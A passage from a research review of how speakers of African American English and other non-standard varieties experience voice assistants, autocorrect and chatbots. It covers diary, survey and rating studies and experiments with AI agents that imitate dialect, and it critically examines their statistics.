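In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 23 of the 30 participants reported frustration, the most common reaction. Seventeen felt bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and ten anxious. The researchers point out that people report similar emotions after discrimination. But the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the reaction came from being an African American user and how much was ordinary annoyance at a product that doesn't work.

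Shame and self-doubt are more distinctive. Liang and Wassink quote a participant in Atlanta who said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Only 27 per cent of their respondents said that voice technology made them self-conscious about their speech, from 17 per cent in Atlanta to 44 per cent in Tucson, while 54 per cent reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion.

Liang and Wassink draw on research about women of colour at work to explain why people who know a failure isn't their fault still blame themselves. In that research, ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, led to shame and self-blame. Clearer ones, such as being confused with someone else, led to anger at the person responsible. A voice assistant that replies "I didn't understand" gives no reason, so the user has to supply one. Liang and Wassink's explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test whether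 the people who found a failure most ambiguous also blamed themselves most.

A red underline is less ambiguous, since it marks a particular word as wrong. The people Basoah and colleagues interviewed responded with anger and self-doubt. "I hate it, absolutely hate it," one woman said of the line under her own name and other Black people's names. She also said the underline made her self-conscious about using a word she knew how to spell. Another participant said the corrections make Black people feel that "we don't know how to talk properly". A third rejected the corrections, saying "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

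### Why the same error can hurt one group more

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel, Devireddy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white Americans that tested whether errors themselves cause such feelings. Participants were told that they were testing a new voice assistant over a video call, but a researcher was playing prepared replies in a synthetic voice so that everyone in the same condition got the same errors, however they spoke.

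The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a high or low error rate. In the high-error condition, five of the 14 replies were wrong. For example, when the participant asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, the assistant announced "Hello" by Adele, and a request for a 30-second timer produced a 13-second one. In the low-error condition, one reply was wrong, because people in trials had doubted that a perfect assistant was real. Afterwards, participants filled in standard psychological questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem, and rated the assistant.

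Black participants in the high-error condition were more self-conscious than those in the low-error condition, had fewer positive feelings and lower self-esteem, and had a lower opinion of the social groups they belonged to. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 in the low-error condition. White participants rated it 5.06 with many errors and 4.77 with few, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The error rate also made little difference to white participants on most other measures. Their self-esteem did fall, but significantly less than that of Black participants.

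Wenzel and colleagues had also predicted that errors would increase Black participants' negative feelings, especially anxiety, but they mention no such increase in their summary of the results. This is surprising given the anger and frustration in the diaries. Perhaps an error in a staged request for a song is too trivial to cause much distress, whereas an error in everyday life can send a message to the wrong person or make someone miss a meeting.

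The researchers explain the racial difference in terms of microaggressions, which are brief, everyday slights that convey something negative about a person's race, intentionally or not. Asking a Black colleague to repeat a clear sentence can be a microaggression. Such a slight may trigger stereotype threat, the worry that arises when a negative stereotype about one's group seems to apply to what one is doing. If a group is often stereotyped as speaking badly, a member who hears "I didn't understand what you said" may think of the stereotype, start monitoring their own speech and feel lower self-esteem. A white speaker usually has no such stereotype to recall and can more easily attribute the error to the machine.

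This can happen with software only if people react to a synthetic voice somewhat as they would to a person. Earlier experiments suggest that they do, since people are polite to computers and judge a computer voice's personality even though they know it isn't human. The assistant in this experiment also sounded like a woman speaking white American English, which may have made the exchange feel more like a misunderstanding between people of different races. Wenzel and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with voices that listeners take to be Black.

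Past experience may add to the effect. Wenzel suggests in a Carnegie Mellon University article, *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants*, that Black people are misunderstood more often, or face more everyday racism, and that "these experiences build up". On this account, an AAE speaker whose teachers corrected "He be missing the bus" would take an assistant's failure as another correction, while someone without that history would take it as a glitch.

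Wenzel calls this a hypothesis, and the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers assigned the error rates at random, so the errors very probably caused the lower self-esteem and poorer ratings among Black participants. But the researchers could not assign race at random, and Black and white participants may have differed in many ways besides their history of being corrected. A better test would measure that history and check whether the participants who had been corrected most reacted most strongly.

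The experiment also compared participants by race rather than dialect. A Black participant who spoke only SAE got the same errors as one who spoke AAE, so we can't tell from the results how much dialect mattered. If stereotype threat is the right explanation, white Southerners and speakers of Bavarian should be vulnerable too, since many people stereotype them as uneducated. This is still a prediction, but the practical problem extends beyond English. Participants told Wenzel and Kaufman about relatives with regional accents that Hindi and Korean devices had trouble recognizing.

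### Adapting, asking for help and giving up

When a system fails, the user often does extra work to make it succeed. Cunningham and colleagues call this invisible labour, because performance tests do not record it. They heard about four kinds from AAE speakers:

- Correcting the output. A researcher who interviews Black patients has to listen to the recordings again and repair the automatic transcripts, which slows down the research.
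- Code-switching in advance. "You have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding," one participant said. Another felt that "I got to change me" and decided that the technology wasn't worth it.
- Asking someone else. One participant owns a Google Home speaker but leaves the talking to a daughter, because "it never understands".
- Typing instead of speaking, and so giving up the convenience that the product promised.

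Larger numbers come from Liang and Wassink, who asked their 215 respondents what they do when voice technology fails. People could choose several answers.

| Response to a failure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 83% |
| Speak louder* | 73% |
| Slow down* | 71% |
| Do the task by hand* | 69% |
| Enunciate more* | 67% |
| Change words or phrases* | 60% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
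| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 27% |
| Ask another person to do it | 22% |

(* Not offered in Atlanta; the share is of the 129 respondents elsewhere.)

Anyone might do much of this on a bad phone line. Speaking louder is not code-switching, and the survey had no SAE speakers for comparison. The same caution applies to the diary study, where 28 of 30 participants said they changed how they talked to voice technology. Mengesha and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people lengthen their vowels after a recognition error, which is not a change of dialect. Asked whether they had to adapt because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of 28 participants agreed and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

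Some people do change dialect. A Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink that when they wanted Siri to respond at once, "I put on my white voice". One of the people interviewed by Wenzel and Kaufman has to mispronounce her relatives' names on purpose to get her assistant to call them. Twenty of the 30 diary participants said that having to change their speech bothered them, 16 found it frustrating, and five felt self-conscious.

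People adapt their writing too. Holt and colleagues asked South Asian English speakers to simulate an interaction with technology, and 28 per cent dropped features of their dialect. One reworded "My childhood experience is still remembered by me" to begin with "I". Both versions are possible in SAE, so this change may be a matter of style. But respondents commented that technology works better with formal English, and one wrote that technology should be what "adapts to humans".

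Voice users switch to SAE so that the software will understand them, whereas autocorrect can change a writer's words to SAE, and the writer then has to change them back. Participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues described retyping slang in messages to friends, sometimes repeatedly, because the phone did not learn from their changes. One resented the intrusion into "my own little chat bubble", where she was using words that her community had created.

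The last resort is to stop. Half of the respondents in Liang and Wassink's survey chose this answer, including 80 per cent of the 25 people in Tucson. Liang and Wassink interpret this as abandoning the technology for good. But they recruited only people who said they regularly used voice technology, so many of those who "stopped" must have given up on one task or one product. Three-quarters of the respondents were also willing to provide voice samples to improve the systems, although one wanted payment for helping to repair a product that had left them "embarrassed, sad, and defeated".

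Chatbot users may withdraw in a way that is harder to notice. A woman told Basoah and colleagues that a coworker texts in AAE but doesn't feel comfortable using it with ChatGPT. The woman herself avoids AI for anything related to her race. She would not ask ChatGPT for a lesson plan on Black history because she expects it to treat the subject superficially. People like these might appear in a company's records as satisfied, regular customers who write SAE.

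Others lower their expectations. The people who spoke to Wenzel and Kaufman did not ask for an assistant to understand everything. One man, who mixes Spanish and English, excused his phone because he had set it to English: "it's not its fault, I guess". Another thought that assistants should recognise accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent". A satisfaction score would not show whether a patient user is making a fair allowance for a difficult technical problem or has got used to poor service.

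### When people welcome correction

Some speakers welcome corrections. Many of the people who spoke to Basoah and colleagues valued help with professional writing, like the AAE speaker in the study by Cunningham and colleagues who loved Microsoft Word's corrections. A business analyst said that the tools help Black people communicate confidently with people around the world. A graduate student thought that they could help someone get a "foot through the door" by writing an email that gets past an automated job screening. Her parents, whose first language is not English, rely on the same underlines that other participants hate, because the suggestions let them check whether their phone has written down what they meant.

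These participants had practical reasons for welcoming corrections, and a developer who removed SAE suggestions to avoid causing offence would take away something they use. But people can welcome a correction without agreeing with the standard behind it. For one woman, Grammarly is a way of dealing with other people's prejudice. She said that people turn to it to sound "a little bit more intelligent", and that the result sounds like "an American person, or like a Caucasian person". When the interviewer asked about this, she explained that she doesn't equate American with white, but that some people do.

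Letting users choose when they want correction may not be enough. Another participant in the same study proposed separate "writer's" and "academic" modes, so that a program would leave her creative writing alone. She then withdrew the idea, saying that if the academic mode meant standard English, "it's still exclusionary".

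## How native speakers rate chatbot replies

Interviews and diaries mostly record failures, because people rarely remember the chatbot replies that were fine. To learn how ordinary replies come across, researchers can show speakers a set of replies and ask them to score each one. Fleisig and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, as the second half of the work in which they counted the dialect features that GPT-3.5 dropped. It covers GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

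### What the raters read

The messages came from native speakers of the same ten varieties as before, two standard and eight non-standard. Fleisig and colleagues used a message only if it or GPT-3.5's earlier reply contained at least one distinctive feature of the variety.

The researchers used two instructions. The first asked the model to reply as the recipient of the message. The second also asked it to match the sender's "dialect, formality, and tone". They tested GPT-3.5 with both instructions and GPT-4 with only the second.

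In both cases the model replied as a friend or relative rather than as an assistant. In a sample from the Jamaican survey, it answered a family letter by assuring the sender that "Mama is doing alright".

Fleisig and colleagues recruited raters through the paid-survey website Prolific and paid them $15 for about an hour's work. They recruited at least 11 people for each variety, and almost 16 on average, which gave 910 responses. They dropped 14 people who were not familiar enough with the variety, for instance because they had not grown up around it.

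Each rater read 12 messages and the replies to them. Six of the replies were plain ones from GPT-3.5, three were from GPT-3.5 imitating the sender, and three were from GPT-4 imitating the sender. At most two people rated each reply. They scored it from 1 to 5 on nine qualities: stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, comprehension, naturalness, formality, warmth, friendliness and respect. For demeaning content, for example, they judged how far the reply reflected demeaning ideas about the English in the message or "the people who speak that way", from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("very much"). At the end, raters could comment in their own words.

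### Scores for ordinary replies

The table compares GPT-3.5's plain replies to the eight non-standard varieties with its plain replies to the two standard ones.

| Quality | Gap in the published study | Gap in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher | 22% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 16% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher | 12% higher |
| Comprehension | 9% lower | 10% lower |
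| Naturalness | 8% lower | 10% lower |
| Respect | about 10% higher | 12% higher |

The first version included the 14 people whom Fleisig and colleagues later dropped. Both sets of figures are in circulation, and press reports add others. For example, Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, gives 18 per cent for stereotyping. All six gaps were statistically significant, although a test like the one Fleisig and colleagues used can overstate certainty when each person supplies several ratings. Warmth, friendliness and formality did not differ significantly.

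A gap of 25 per cent is a difference between two average scores, not the share of replies that were demeaning. If replies to the standard varieties averaged 1.6 for demeaning content, replies to the others would average 2.0, which is still closer to "not at all" than to "very much". An average of 2.0 could mean that every rater found every reply slightly demeaning, or that three-quarters of the scores were 1 and a quarter were 5, which would be much more alarming.

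The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers had been scored from 0 to 4, the averages in this example would be 0.6 and 1.0, and the gap would be 67 per cent. For the same reason, readers cannot use the percentages to rank the harms. A drop in comprehension from 4.4 to 4.0 is a change of 9 per cent and a rise in demeaning content from 1.6 to 2.0 is a change of 25 per cent, but both are changes of 0.4 points. Someone who reads only the percentages may wrongly conclude that misunderstanding was the smaller problem.

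Ratings also varied widely between the non-standard varieties. Raters found the replies to Indian and Jamaican English the most demeaning, and those to Irish English and AAE the least. Stereotyping scores were especially high for Nigerian, Indian and Irish English. Jamaican and Singaporean raters saw the most condescension, but raters of every non-standard variety saw more of it than raters of SAE and Standard British English. Raters found the replies to Nigerian English slightly more natural than those to the standard varieties, and the replies to Scottish, Indian and Singaporean English and AAE much less natural.

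The average ratings for the two baseline varieties, SAE and Standard British English, were within a quarter of a point of each other on seven of the nine qualities. They differed by more on the other two, including demeaning content, which had the largest headline gap.

The survey did not ask raters to explain individual scores, so it isn't clear what they found demeaning in these replies. GPT-3.5 had removed almost all the dialect grammar, so they were mostly not reacting to a bad imitation. They may have disliked the content or tone, or taken an answer in SAE as a comment on how the sender wrote.

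### Two awkward findings

Replies to every non-standard variety except AAE scored higher on stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. The exception surprised Fleisig and colleagues because other researchers had found so much evidence of bias against AAE. They suggest that OpenAI may have worked specifically on AAE, but they don't know whether it did.

The type of text may also have mattered. The AAE messages were tweets, whereas most of the other non-standard messages were personal letters, which contain more about family life and so give a model more opportunity to reply with clichés about it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Singaporean messages were text messages, and replies to them still scored higher on stereotyping.

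The finding does not contradict the work of Hofmann and his colleagues, because the bias they found was in word probabilities, which raters cannot see when they read a finished reply.

Surprisingly, raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties more respectful, even though they found them more demeaning and condescending. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may hear a standard variety as respectful. That would make sense if raters took "respectful" to mean polite, since a polite reply can still be condescending.

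The groups may also have used the scale differently. If some groups of raters tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question, their scores for demeaning content, stereotyping, condescension and respect would all rise, as they did here. This habit would not explain why comprehension and naturalness fell, but it could inflate the three gaps that people quote most often.

### When the model imitates the sender

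Telling GPT-3.5 to match the sender's writing style made its replies worse. Across the ten varieties, stereotyping scores were 9 per cent higher and comprehension scores 6 per cent lower than for its replies without that instruction. The replies also became less formal, which some people might welcome.

When GPT-4 did the same task, raters thought it understood the messages better than GPT-3.5 did, whether GPT-3.5 was imitating or simply replying. They also found GPT-4's imitations warmer and friendlier, but gave them stereotyping scores 18 per cent higher than those of GPT-3.5's imitations, according to Fleisig and colleagues.

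The 18 per cent figure compares GPT-4's imitations of dialect with GPT-3.5's. In a summary for a general audience, Fleisig and colleagues wrote of dialect discrimination that newer models "might make it worse". This is a fair worry about imitation, but nobody rated GPT-4's ordinary replies, so the study cannot show whether they were better or worse than GPT-3.5's.

The increase was larger for speakers of the standard varieties. In the first version of the paper, stereotyping scores rose by 39 per cent for the two standard varieties and by 12 per cent for the eight non-standard ones. Demeaning content rose by 25 per cent for the standard varieties and did not change for the others. GPT-4 therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups by treating speakers of the standard varieties worse, which a developer who tracked only the gap would have recorded as progress.

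The evidence about imitation is in one respect stronger than the evidence about ordinary replies, because every rater saw all three kinds of reply, so a generous rater would raise all three averages. However, the instruction covered the sender's formality and tone as well as the dialect, and an overly familiar reply may annoy people even if its dialect is perfect.

The raters' comments were mixed. A Jamaican rater was "kind of impressed that ChatGPT could understand that much", and a Nigerian rater was glad that it was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". Another Nigerian felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit". A speaker of Singlish, or colloquial Singaporean English, found "the super exaggerated Singlish in one of the responses" slightly "cringeworthy". One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE at all, which raises the separate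 question of whether people want a system to use their dialect.

Speakers of the standard varieties also had complaints, including that some replies were "excessively friendly". People commented after reading all 12 replies, so a complaint about the chatbot in general may have been prompted by the imitations.

### How far to trust the comparison

The messages in standard varieties all came from Reddit forums about American and British cities. The others were tweets in AAE, text messages in Singaporean English, and personal letters in the remaining six varieties. The comparison between standard and non-standard English is therefore also a comparison between Reddit posts and other kinds of writing. Whatever the dialect, a letter full of relatives' names and half-finished stories is harder to understand and answer well than a question to strangers about a city. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge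 that the texts differed in formality.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, criticise both Fleisig and colleagues and Hofmann's group for using messages that were not written to a chatbot. They also show how such text can introduce differences unrelated to dialect. Hofmann's group used pairs of tweets in which paid workers had translated AAE into SAE. The workers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and many also removed swear words without being asked. In more than 10 per cent of the pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than the SAE version. Fleisig and colleagues used no such translations, but without pairs they cannot show how ChatGPT would have answered the same message in SAE.

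The raters also differed by variety, with Nigerians scoring the replies to Nigerians and Americans scoring the replies to Americans. If Nigerians are quicker to notice a slight, the replies to Nigerian English will score worse even if they are no ruder.

The study cannot show whether a worse rating reflects a worse reply or a more sensitive reader. This is a flaw if the ratings are used to measure how ChatGPT's behaviour changes with dialect. It is less of a problem if they are used to measure perceived harm, which partly depends on the reader's sensitivity. A remark can hurt more when the reader has heard it many times before.

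The raters judged replies to letters that other people had written. They could not know what the sender had meant, so their comprehension scores are partly guesses. They may also have taken less offence at a condescending reply than the sender would have. But a survey that asks about demeaning content 12 times encourages people to look for it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Prolific was open only to residents of most OECD countries, Croatia and South Africa. The Indian, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian and Singaporean raters therefore lived abroad, and Prolific's users were mainly in Europe and North America. Fleisig and colleagues were not aware of any effect on their findings, but a Nigerian in London may have grown more used to British English or more alert to being stereotyped than someone in Lagos, and so might answer differently.

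The result still has some value despite these problems, which do not all bias it in the same direction. Raters scored replies to all eight non-standard varieties as more condescending, although the messages included letters, texts and tweets and the raters came from very different places. This consistency is better evidence than any of the percentages. The ranking of individual varieties is much weaker because it rests on roughly 15 people and perhaps 45 plain replies per variety.

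### Earlier ratings by AAE speakers

*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* asked dialect speakers for scores a year before *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* did. It avoided the problem of different raters by having the same few people judge text in both AAE and SAE.

The researchers collected AAE from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups. Four students who spoke AAE rewrote the texts in SAE, which produced 346 pairs. The researchers then had several models translate in both directions. Annotators from the same group rated a sample of 100 texts and their rewrites on four five-point scales: whether the rewrite seemed to be written by a person, whether it was in the right dialect, whether it kept the original's meaning, and whether it kept the original's tone. No annotator rated a text they had rewritten.

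GPT-4's SAE was convincing, averaging 4.74 for dialect, but it scored only 3.96 for keeping the meaning of the AAE original, compared with 4.53 for the students' own SAE versions. From SAE into AAE, GPT-4 scored 4.67 for meaning. GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT also lost more meaning when they started from AAE. The models evidently had more trouble interpreting AAE than producing convincing AAE.

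One of the originals was "been wilding since a juvi, she was a good girl". The human version begins "I was wild since I was a juvenile". ChatGPT wrote that the speaker had been behaving recklessly "since my time in juvenile detention". This would count as a loss of meaning on the scales, but they didn't measure any other harm that might come from wrongly implying that an AAE speaker has a criminal record.

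Models also tend to remove swear words, which could lower the scores for meaning and tone even when the model understands the text. To check this, the researchers scored texts with and without offensive words separately. For GPT-4, the difference in meaning scores between the two directions was 1.29 points for texts with offensive words and 0.56 for the rest, so swearing accounts for only part of the difference.

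The study is small. Its annotators were students aged 20 to 28 who had helped build the dataset, and they rated translations, not replies to a user. They gave the genuine AAE originals only 3.66 out of 5 for seeming human, so that scale may not be a good test of the models. The result still supports the comprehension gap that Fleisig and colleagues found later, and it does so without comparing groups of raters.

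### Ratings of newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the ratings of demeaning and stereotyping content with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest work, *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties compared 100 pairs of replies per variety and chose the reply that better showed how a model should respond. A condescending reply can still be chosen if the other one is worse.

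De Timmerman and colleagues also collected preferences in 200 comparisons of conversational turns written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The linguist who had supplied the answers for their detection task made all the choices, and again no AAE speakers took part. GPT-4.1 mini won clearly, but its longer turns may partly explain this, because the linguist preferred the longer turn 72 per cent of the time when ties are excluded.

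Chatbot replies have changed since 2024, at least for some users. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five current chatbots still answer AAE in SAE but often answer Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, without being told to. For users who write in Pidgin, raters' scores for GPT-4's imitations may be a better guide than the scores for GPT-3.5's plain replies.

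## When a system speaks the user's dialect

Chatbots usually reply in SAE to users who write in AAE. The obvious remedy is to have them reply in AAE, which current models can do. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to reply in the user's variety, it produced AAE features at 57 per cent of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1 per cent without that request.

AAE speakers may not want a system to reply in AAE. Fleisig and colleagues found that raters scored replies imitating the user's dialect worse for stereotyping than ordinary replies, and one rater found the idea itself disturbing. Other researchers have since asked more Black Americans how they feel about software that uses AAE, and the answers are mixed.

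### An experiment with two agents

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 498 Black Americans who spoke AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used Queer slang, which differs from SAE mainly in vocabulary. The researchers expected both groups to trust, like and rely on an agent more if it used their own dialect.

Each participant watched two videos of less than a minute, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each video, they answered ten questions about details that most viewers miss, such as "What color watch was the woman wearing?" An agent offered help with every question, using SAE for one video and the participant's dialect for the other, in varying order. Participants could accept the agent's response or work out the answer themselves. They were told they would earn points for accepting a correct response and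 be penalized for accepting a wrong one.

Participants saw only the opening words of replies that the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-4, and did not talk to a chatbot themselves. The SAE agent might say "Of course, I think it's..." and the AAE agent "Fa sho, I feel like it's...", but the answer was left out. Participants therefore had to judge the agent by how it spoke.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
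|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher for SAE (d = 0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trust | Higher for SAE (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for SAE (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower for SAE (0.21) | Lower for SAE (0.25) |
| Social presence | No clear difference | Higher for slang (0.23) |
| Preferred agent | SAE, chosen by 70% (0.44) | Even split |

Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with someone warm and sociable. The numbers in brackets are values of Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual scores vary:

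d = (average for one agent − average for the other) / standard deviation

AAE speakers accepted 72 per cent of the SAE agent's suggestions and 68 per cent of the AAE agent's. Before rounding, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, or about one extra suggestion in every 28. Acceptance rates varied much more between participants, with a standard deviation of roughly 29 points. Dividing the gap by that standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.12, which is below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The effect on trust is also slight. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the SAE agent would be higher than one of the AAE agent about 55 times in 100.

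The preference for the SAE agent looks stronger, but its d of 0.44 reflects only how many AAE speakers chose that agent (70 per cent, against 50 for an even split), not how strongly they preferred it. Participants had to pick one agent, so someone with a slight preference counted as much as someone who felt insulted. A large majority can therefore choose the same agent even when differences in trust and frustration are small.

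These figures leave out about a fifth of the AAE speakers. Basoah and colleagues analysed only the 399 who said that the AAE agent was "definitely" using AAE and the SAE agent "not at all". They applied the same rule to the Queer slang group, which left 406. The rule makes sense because people who don't notice a dialect can't react to it, but it also excluded anyone who thought the agent only "sometimes" sounded like AAE, perhaps because the imitation was subtle or unconvincing. The results apply to people who noticed obvious AAE and who already knew from the screening questions that AAE was the subject of the study.

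The difference in reliance may not be due to dialect. Earlier research found that people rely on an answer that begins with "I believe it's" 64 per cent of the time, and on one that begins with "I think it's" 44 per cent of the time. The AAE version changed "I believe it's" to "think it's". It also changed "I would answer it's", which had a reliance rate of 68 per cent, to "I'd say it's". The closest phrase in the earlier research, "I would say it's", had a rate of 52 per cent. Drops of 20 and 16 points on two of the ten questions would lower average reliance by 3.6 points, which is the whole gap. The other eight translations could have raised or lowered reliance, so dialect may still have had an effect.

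The Queer slang agent used slang only in its greeting and worded its confidence statements in SAE, as in "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's..." Participants accepted 71 per cent of the SAE agent's suggestions and 69 per cent of the slang agent's. Basoah and colleagues write in their summary that both groups relied more on the SAE agent, but the difference for Queer slang is small enough to be due to chance.

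### When the imitation is better

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, had 228 Black Americans judge longer and more careful imitations. The annotators read the beginning of a passage and rated a continuation. The passages came from interviews with AAE speakers, tweets in AAE, and National Public Radio interviews in SAE. The continuation was either the original or one generated by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral, and annotators did not know which they were reading. They rated their agreement with six statements from -2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). The table gives the averages for three of the statements.

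| Source | Continuation by | Sounds like a Black American | Makes fun of Black speech | Would offend me from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE interviews | Real speaker | 0.39 | -0.88 | -0.78 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.01 | -0.57 | -0.86 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.85 | -0.46 | -0.53 |
| | Mixtral | 0.85 | -0.74 | -0.86 |
| AAE tweets | Real writer | -0.30 | -0.79 | -0.96 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | -0.57 | -0.57 |
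| | Llama 3 | 0.22 | 0.14 | -0.07 |
| | Mixtral | 0.37 | -0.20 | -0.55 |
| SAE radio | Real speaker | 0.15 | -1.47 | -1.48 |

The annotators found the models' interview answers at least as convincing as the real ones and, on average, neither mocking nor offensive. But they leaned slightly towards calling Llama's tweets mockery, and were neutral about whether they would take offence at them. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that models with suitable instructions can write AAE that is about as authentic as transcribed speech.

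The real texts may have been easy to match, because the interview transcripts contained notes of laughter and other marks that could make them read awkwardly, and the annotators didn't think the genuine tweets sounded like a Black American. A model can also score well by overdoing the dialect. Ratings of whether the text contained AAE features averaged 1.18 for GPT-4o mini's interview answers and 0.18 for the speakers' own words. More dialect does not always make text more authentic, as Dunlap and McCoy's counts of "ain't" show.

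Text from all three models also scored higher for mockery than the real text, in both the interviews and the tweets. Only the difference for Llama's tweets was statistically significant, but with about 120 ratings per average and a strict test, the study could easily have missed real differences.

Some annotators reacted strongly even when the average reaction was mild. One strongly agreed that Mixtral was making fun of Black speech when it wrote "it ain' jus 'bout where yuh from". In a passage generated by GPT-4o mini, an interviewee praised some teachers by saying "they be lookin' out for the kids". This is a correct use of habitual "be", but an annotator strongly agreed that such a passage would be offensive from a chatbot.

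An ordinary user would probably not get AAE of this quality, because the researchers gave the models between two and five samples of real AAE to copy. Without samples, the models ignored instructions, refused to answer or wrote something that did not fit the conversation. The models were also answering as a person being interviewed, and an answer that is believable from a woman talking about her neighbourhood could still be unwelcome from a bank's chatbot.

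### How much dialect is too much

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested AAE in roles that chatbots fill, using 100 scripted conversations in customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrote the lines of the doctor, teacher or other helper in AAE at low, medium and high strength. Twelve students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated the results.

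The SAE version scored best on every quality, with its biggest leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Scores generally fell as the AAE became denser, but the students rated the versions with low and medium AAE density about as inoffensive as the SAE version.

The "high" versions contained more AAE, but also a different kind. Most of the increase came from respelling words to show pronunciation, which happened more than three times per reply on average. Like the dropped letters in ChatGPT's imitation of a Southern accent, these spellings can come across as a caricature, and they are tiring to read. Raters who disliked the densest versions may not have objected to AAE grammar.

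The results for speech support this reading. Finch and colleagues also gave the chatbot a synthetic voice modelled on a recording of an African American speaker, and eight students rated it. This voice with SAE wording was the most successful combination. It scored higher than the same words in a standard American voice on qualities including ease of communication, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot, but slightly lower on clarity. With a little AAE in the wording, it still scored higher than the standard voice for warmth, but with a lot of AAE it scored lower on most qualities. The improvements were modest and the groups very small, so the exact ranking could easily change with other raters.

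Speakers of other varieties also seem to want an assistant to use less dialect than they do. The linguists and native speakers who helped build *DialectLLM* went through a standard list of grammatical features and marked which ones people use and which ones a chatbot should use. For some varieties, they ruled out as many as 90 per cent of the listed features for chatbots. They all agreed, for example, that people use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a chatbot should not.

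The researchers then wrote assistant replies in two styles, one with the features that people use and one with only the features the annotators had approved for chatbots. Native speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English preferred the restrained style in 81 per cent of pairs and the fuller one in 4 per cent. Irish raters chose the restrained style almost every time. Indian raters chose it in 53 per cent of pairs and mostly had no clear preference in the rest. Both styles used local words and spellings, such as "car parks" and "travellers" in the Australian replies, so the raters objected to the extra grammatical features and fillers.

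The size of that majority should be treated with caution. In a companion comparison, the researchers told raters that a model "generally should not" use nonstandard constructions, and they say they repeated the procedure for this one. If they also repeated that instruction, they had partly told the raters what to prefer. The fuller replies could also be clumsy. One Australian example calls roadside restaurants "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals", so raters may have rejected the writing as much as the dialect. Neither style was plain SAE, so the comparison can't show whether raters wanted any dialect at all.

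Another gap in both experiments with AAE chatbots is that the agents were not adapting to anything an AAE speaker had said. In the conversations Finch and colleagues used, the person talking to the chatbot speaks SAE. Basoah and colleagues asked their questions in SAE, and participants only clicked on a choice. The agents were like a shop assistant who greets a Black customer in AAE before the customer has spoken. Some people who would dislike that might not mind an AAE reply to a message they had written in AAE.

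### Why people might object

Poor imitation is the simplest explanation, and the phrases that Basoah and colleagues used give it considerable support. The researchers checked each phrase by asking five people, who could be of any background, which dialect or social group they associated with it. A phrase passed if four of the five chose AAE. A caricature would pass this test easily because it is so recognisable. One phrase that passed was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be...", which introduced the colour of the woman's watch. An AAE speaker would have little reason to use habitual "be" there. One participant said that the AAE agent "sounds like a joke and not natural".

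Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the whole problem, so better models may not solve it. The students in the study by Finch and colleagues judged the low and medium AAE to be mostly grammatical and faithful to the original meaning, but they still preferred SAE. The ratings of real speech that Sandoval and colleagues collected are stronger evidence. When annotators imagined a chatbot saying the words of real people, they disagreed less firmly that they would be offended by the words of AAE speakers (-0.78) than by words from the radio (-1.48), though no machine had generated either. The subjects of the conversations may explain some of this difference, since people say things to a friend with a tape recorder that they wouldn't say on public radio. The corresponding difference for tweets was not statistically significant.

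Other people would object even to perfect AAE, because they see it as appropriation, or an outsider taking something that belongs to a community. Using AAE signals that one shares its speakers' history, so a person who picks it up to seem friendly can cause offence however good the grammar is. A chatbot has no family or neighbourhood to learn AAE from, and the company that owns it may profit from a way of speaking that people have lost jobs and housing because of. On this view, a more convincing imitation could be worse. One participant disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if it was "programmed by someone who isn't Black".

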